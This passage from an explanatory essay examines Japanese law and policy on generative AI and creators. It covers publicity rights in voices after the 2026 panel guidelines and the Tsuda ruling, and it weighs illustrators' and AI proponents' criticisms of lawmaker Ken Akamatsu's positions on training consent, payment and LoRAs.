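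In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice convened a panel, chaired by Tamura, to work out how these rules apply to AI, and the panel's guidelines appeared in August. According to the ministry's summary, *生成AIによるパブリシティ権侵害等に関する解釈指針* (2026), the right also covers voices. In one of the panel's examples, someone earns money by posting a song in an AI imitation of a famous singer's voice. The singer could seek damages and ask the platform to delete the post.

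An AI voice is rarely identical to the real one, so the panel would also consider the title and description. Labelling a song "AI singer X" makes infringement more likely. Human impressionists usually don't infringe, because they perform with their own voice and skill, but they may if listeners mistake them for the real person.

The panel also thought that an AI company probably infringes if it charges for a system that easily reproduces a particular celebrity and uses that ease as a selling point. The panel could not agree on whether training such a system is itself an infringement, but thought a court could sometimes intervene to prevent a later infringement.

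Performers have welcomed the guidelines cautiously. In its guide to the draft, *声優・実演家のためのやさしい解説ドキュメント* (2026), the Japan Actors Union warned members that using a voice without permission is not automatically unlawful. Courts would consider the purpose, context, profit and harm in each case.

The Tokyo District Court agreed on 30 September 2026 that the publicity right can protect a voice. The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued TikTok's operator over videos whose narration resembled his voice. One account had posted at least 188 of them between July 2024 and September 2025 and earned ¥500,000 to ¥750,000 a month, according to Park (2026) in *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다*.

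Tsuda nevertheless lost, because the operator had already deleted the videos and the account data and the court found that he had nothing left to gain from a removal order. KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却* (2026) reported that the court described a voice as a symbol of a person's identity, like a face, and held that the right can cover a voice if it attracts customers.

The defence argued that the account holder had trained the AI on a friend's voice. This resembles the statement on Civitai that the LoRA's maker had used only their own pictures. The argument is less useful in a publicity case, because the main issue is whether the audience recognizes the person. An illustrator who sues for copyright infringement must prove dependence, so the source of the training data matters more.

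Voice actors still want more than guidelines. In its own rules for AI voices, published on 15 October, the Japan Actors Union drew attention to an international actors' federation's call for specific consent, transparency and fair pay. *Shimbun Akahata* used the union's rules to argue for stronger performers' rights in the Copyright Act and a binding AI law. The government's 2026 intellectual property plan also leaves open the possibility of legislation, including changes to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act.

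Illustrators gain less from these developments. The publicity right can cover an artist's name, so someone who sells a LoRA under a famous illustrator's name might infringe it even if the pictures copy only a style. But the panel's examples involve actors, singers and voice actors. A court might also treat a hobbyist's free LoRA differently. If the seller removed the name, the publicity right would probably not help the illustrator, because a drawing style is not part of a person's likeness.

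## Why do illustrators and AI proponents both criticize Akamatsu?

Illustrators who are worried about AI want the right to keep their work out of training, and Akamatsu has not offered it. AI proponents criticize him for wanting companies to pay for training that Article 30-4 already allows, and for warning people who use LoRAs that they may be infringing copyright.

There is little published criticism of Akamatsu himself. The most detailed comes from the unnamed critic who annotated the translation of his June 2023 speech. The volunteers who run the wiki hosting the translation promote a petition for an "AI law" to protect creators, although they ask editors to aim for neutrality. Artists' groups and individual manga artists have made similar complaints about AI without naming Akamatsu. No prominent AI proponent appears to have criticized him by name, though some may have on social media.

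### The right to refuse

The critic wrote that "they", apparently Akamatsu and his colleagues, would "under no circumstances" allow opt-in or opt-out. This overstates what Akamatsu said. He was "hesitant" about opt-in because of foreign competition and loopholes, and he called opt-out technically complex. But an illustrator who wanted to refuse was no better off than if Akamatsu had ruled out both.

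His practical reasons also don't address why many artists object. In summer 2023, Ho, Ema and Tajmel interviewed two representatives of Arts Workers Japan, an association of freelance artists and entertainers, for *The Impacts of Text-to-Image Generative AI on Creative Professionals* (2024). The representatives said some artists they had surveyed felt that training AI without permission was like stealing the results of many years of craftsmanship.

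People who regard AI training as theft won't change their minds just because it is hard to police. In the speech, Akamatsu didn't argue that training takes nothing that belongs to artists, nor did he accept their claim and look for ways to enforce it. But he wanted companies to pay creators, which suggests he thought creators were owed something.

Ho and colleagues also interviewed nine computer science students and researchers at a Tokyo university. Most saw nothing wrong with training on public images and compared it to how people learn by looking, but they believed that artists who prohibit training should be able to opt out. They were more open to an opt-out than Akamatsu, although nine people from one university cannot represent AI researchers in general. Several said they might feel differently about the technology if they were artists.

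Akamatsu ended his speech at the Waseda conference on 10 June 2023 by addressing people who dislike AI and don't want others to copy or use their work. He said he did not want to ignore them and added, "I plan to proceed with respect for these views." He received dozens of messages each day, many from illustrators with grievances. A major complaint was about dubious businesses that profited from LoRAs. The messages don't show how many illustrators agreed, since the same people may have written repeatedly and satisfied ones had little reason to write.

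The promise committed him to listening but not to any particular rule. His most practical offer to these artists was support for sites that restrict AI, such as Pixiv. Such restrictions can keep AI pictures away from artists who dislike them, but they don't stop developers from copying the artists' pictures for training, which these artists had asked people not to do.

### Payment and lawsuits

The critic also thought Akamatsu contradicted himself when he reported that AI companies were ready to compensate creators and later conceded that they were losing money. The statements are compatible, because a company can be willing to pay but unable to afford it, and Akamatsu raised the problem himself. But he had no alternative plan if the companies did not pay, so the critic's complaint that he lacked a mechanism is fair.

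Some artists have concerns that payment would not resolve. The manga artist Rokuro Shinofusa told the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that artists take years to develop a style, but if copies became popular and spread within months, the public could quickly tire of it and the artist might lose the desire to draw. Otaku USA Magazine quoted his remarks in an article about a survey in which almost 60 percent of respondents feared that AI would cost them work.

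Shinofusa's argument also applies to Akamatsu's official models, though Shinofusa was not discussing them. Artists would earn money from licensed models, but the models would add to the supply of pictures in their style. Akamatsu wanted these models to be powerful and easy to use, which would make the oversupply worse. An artist could limit it by charging a high price or restricting the number of pictures, but customers might then return to the unofficial versions.

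Some people object to AI art even when the artist consents. When Reiji Miyajima posted the AI picture he had made from his own drawings, Siliconera found the first replies mixed. Some people thought it was fine because he had used his own art, and others wondered whether AI could lighten manga artists' workloads. But some rejected AI altogether, and licensing cannot resolve that objection. Niche Gamer had found most fans supportive, though replies to one post are a poor measure of opinion.

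Arts Workers Japan made the more practical complaint that most creative workers cannot afford to sue or easily prove the damage, and it urged the government to set up consultation desks. In his post about Higuchi, probably from 2024, Akamatsu recommended a free legal advice service close to what the association had requested. The service helps artists find out whether a case is worth bringing, but they still have to pay for the lawsuit.

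Ho and colleagues interviewed a lawyer who suggested moving part of the burden of proving dependence from the artist to the defendant. The presumption of dependence in the Cultural Council's guidance partly does this, but the artist must still show that the picture was in the training data, which is difficult when developers do not disclose their data in detail.

### How much do professionals use AI?

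The critic disputed Akamatsu's claims that game companies already used AI and that manga artists often did, but later evidence partly supports Akamatsu. Takahiro Ozawa, who writes for the two-person manga team Ume, said in a spring 2024 presentation that the team began using the image generator Midjourney in production in 2022. In 2023 he also wrote a ChatGPT prompt to help with stories. So at least one professional team was using AI before Akamatsu spoke, but one team is not enough to show that manga artists "often" did.

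The evidence about games dates from after the speech. The studio Level-5 was on the agenda of the government's AI and intellectual property panel on 11 December 2023, according to the panel's minutes. At a 2025 publishing seminar, the lawyer Hajime Idei cited the studio's presentation as an example of how AI can help with drafts and ideas. This suggests that an established studio had found a use for AI by the end of 2023, though the critic could still have been right about the situation in June.

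Wider use of AI might not reassure illustrators, because studios that use it for character art may commission less from freelancers. About one in five manga artists and illustrators say AI has reduced their income, according to Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan’s Manga Artists and Illustrators*, which cites the newspaper Nikkei. The figure reflects what the artists believe, and they may not know why a client stopped hiring them.

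Another problem with Akamatsu's argument that AI can take over tedious work is that new artists learn by doing that work. Manga artists usually delegate backgrounds, tracing and colouring to assistants, and many began their own careers as assistants. A professor of media industries told Ho and colleagues that AI was unlikely to replace star manga artists but could automate assistants' jobs. New artists would then lose a way to learn the craft and how to keep to a production schedule.

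In the speech, Akamatsu mentioned the fear that fewer people would practise drawing, but he did not say how beginners would learn if AI did the assistants' work. He is well placed to answer that question because he runs a recruitment site for assistants.

### Speaking for creators

Akamatsu's roles as a lawmaker and as an executive director of the Cartoonists Association can conflict. Creators may want him to oppose government policy, while the governing party expects him, as a member, to support it. The critic never mentions his party membership in the notes, so there is little evidence that this conflict has been important in the dispute over AI.

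His choice of words could nevertheless make worried artists doubt that he was speaking for them. He wondered aloud what to call "them", the people opposed to AI, and settled on "regulators of image-generating AI". He also said that opponents isolating themselves might seem negative at first but had some benefit. Yet he had just said that most creators felt negatively about image generators, so he was talking about many of the people his association represents.

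Akamatsu in effect answered that he listened to both sides. He said he made a point of hearing from people who opposed AI, and his party post let him question the largest AI companies directly. Few illustrators have that access, but it benefits them only if he presses for what they want, and he did not press for opt-in. The conflict is greater now that he is in the government, where his job is to help carry out its policies.

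His return to office has so far drawn little documented criticism from illustrators, and the complaints ITmedia AI+ reported about his Gennai manga were not about AI art.

### The proponents' case

A proponent could accuse Akamatsu of giving in to hostility towards AI by asking companies to pay for lawful training. Rootport, a novelist, blogger and manga scriptwriter, made a general argument of this kind in *Should Generative AI be BANNED?* in February 2023, four months before Akamatsu's speech and without mentioning him. The news site Rest of World had asked for Rootport's opinion on two ideas from Japanese politicians. Rootport opposed both requiring artists' permission for training and creating a licence that would let developers pay artists.

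One reason was that AI lets artists make things they could not make alone. Someone who draws well but cannot plot could get help with the story from a chatbot. An artist who wants to draw a fantasy world but struggles with backgrounds could have AI draw them. Akamatsu agrees and made much the same case in his speech.

Rootport also argued that regulation wouldn't work unless other countries joined in. Every country wants to lead in AI, so effective limits would require something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Japan would fall behind if it acted alone. Akamatsu used a milder version of this argument against opt-in.

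They differ over payment. Akamatsu said in the speech that Japan had to pay creators properly if it wanted high-quality data sets and reliable AI of its own. This partly answers the charge that he would burden developers, since paid creators have a reason to supply better material. But a Japanese start-up that contributed to his fund would have higher costs than a foreign rival that did not. If the fund took a share of revenue, as in the YouTube agreement he used as a model, even an unprofitable company would have to pay.

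Official models are easier to defend against this objection because the artist and the company would both choose to take part. Rootport reported that professional illustrators in Japan were starting to train AI on their own styles, so a proponent has little reason to object if some of them sell access.

Rootport also argued that AI does not plagiarize. Stable Diffusion, a widely used base model, had reportedly learned from 2.3 billion images but took up only a few gigabytes, too little space to hold them. A 4-gigabyte file would have less than two bytes per image, about enough for two letters of text. The model therefore cannot be a collage of everything it was trained on, although it could have memorized a small number of pictures.

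Rootport's argument about file size is weaker for the LoRAs that worry Akamatsu most than it is for base models. A 30-megabyte add-on of this kind, trained on thirty drawings, has a megabyte for each, which is enough for an ordinary compressed picture. The file's size therefore doesn't rule out that it contains the drawings, though it doesn't prove that the drawings are there.

Rootport accepted that AI would hurt some people, such as illustrators who mass-produce generic pictures for mobile games, and that those people had a right to be angry. But he argued on utilitarian grounds that the benefits to society outweighed the losses. Even if that is true, the people who benefit may not be the ones who lose work. Akamatsu's fund was meant to return some of the gains to creative industries, so a utilitarian could support it if it cost developers little.

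### The warning to LoRA users

Akamatsu's post about Higuchi is the statement most likely to annoy hobbyists. According to Liu's summary, Akamatsu said that the LoRA's users and developers "would be considered to be breaking copyright law". A hobbyist who read only that might conclude that using any LoRA of an artist's style is illegal.

The law is narrower, and so was Akamatsu's point. He was discussing pictures that resemble an existing work, not those that share only a style, and he did not claim that the training was unlawful. Proponents could reasonably ask him to say this more clearly, but he did not misstate the law in a way that threatens ordinary training.

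News coverage may have made the post seem more significant than it was. ComicBook.com's headline was *Japanese Politician Suggests AI Protection Is Coming for Manga Artists*, but Akamatsu had not announced a new law.

Liu also wondered whether laws against AI imitation would affect human fans who draw other people's characters. Akamatsu has good reason to care, because a law that protected style from all imitators would threaten the fan artists he has defended since 2011. A law that applied only to AI would avoid this, but lawmakers would have to decide how to treat a fan who draws a picture by hand and uses AI for the background. Akamatsu did not say in the 2023 speech where he would draw that line.
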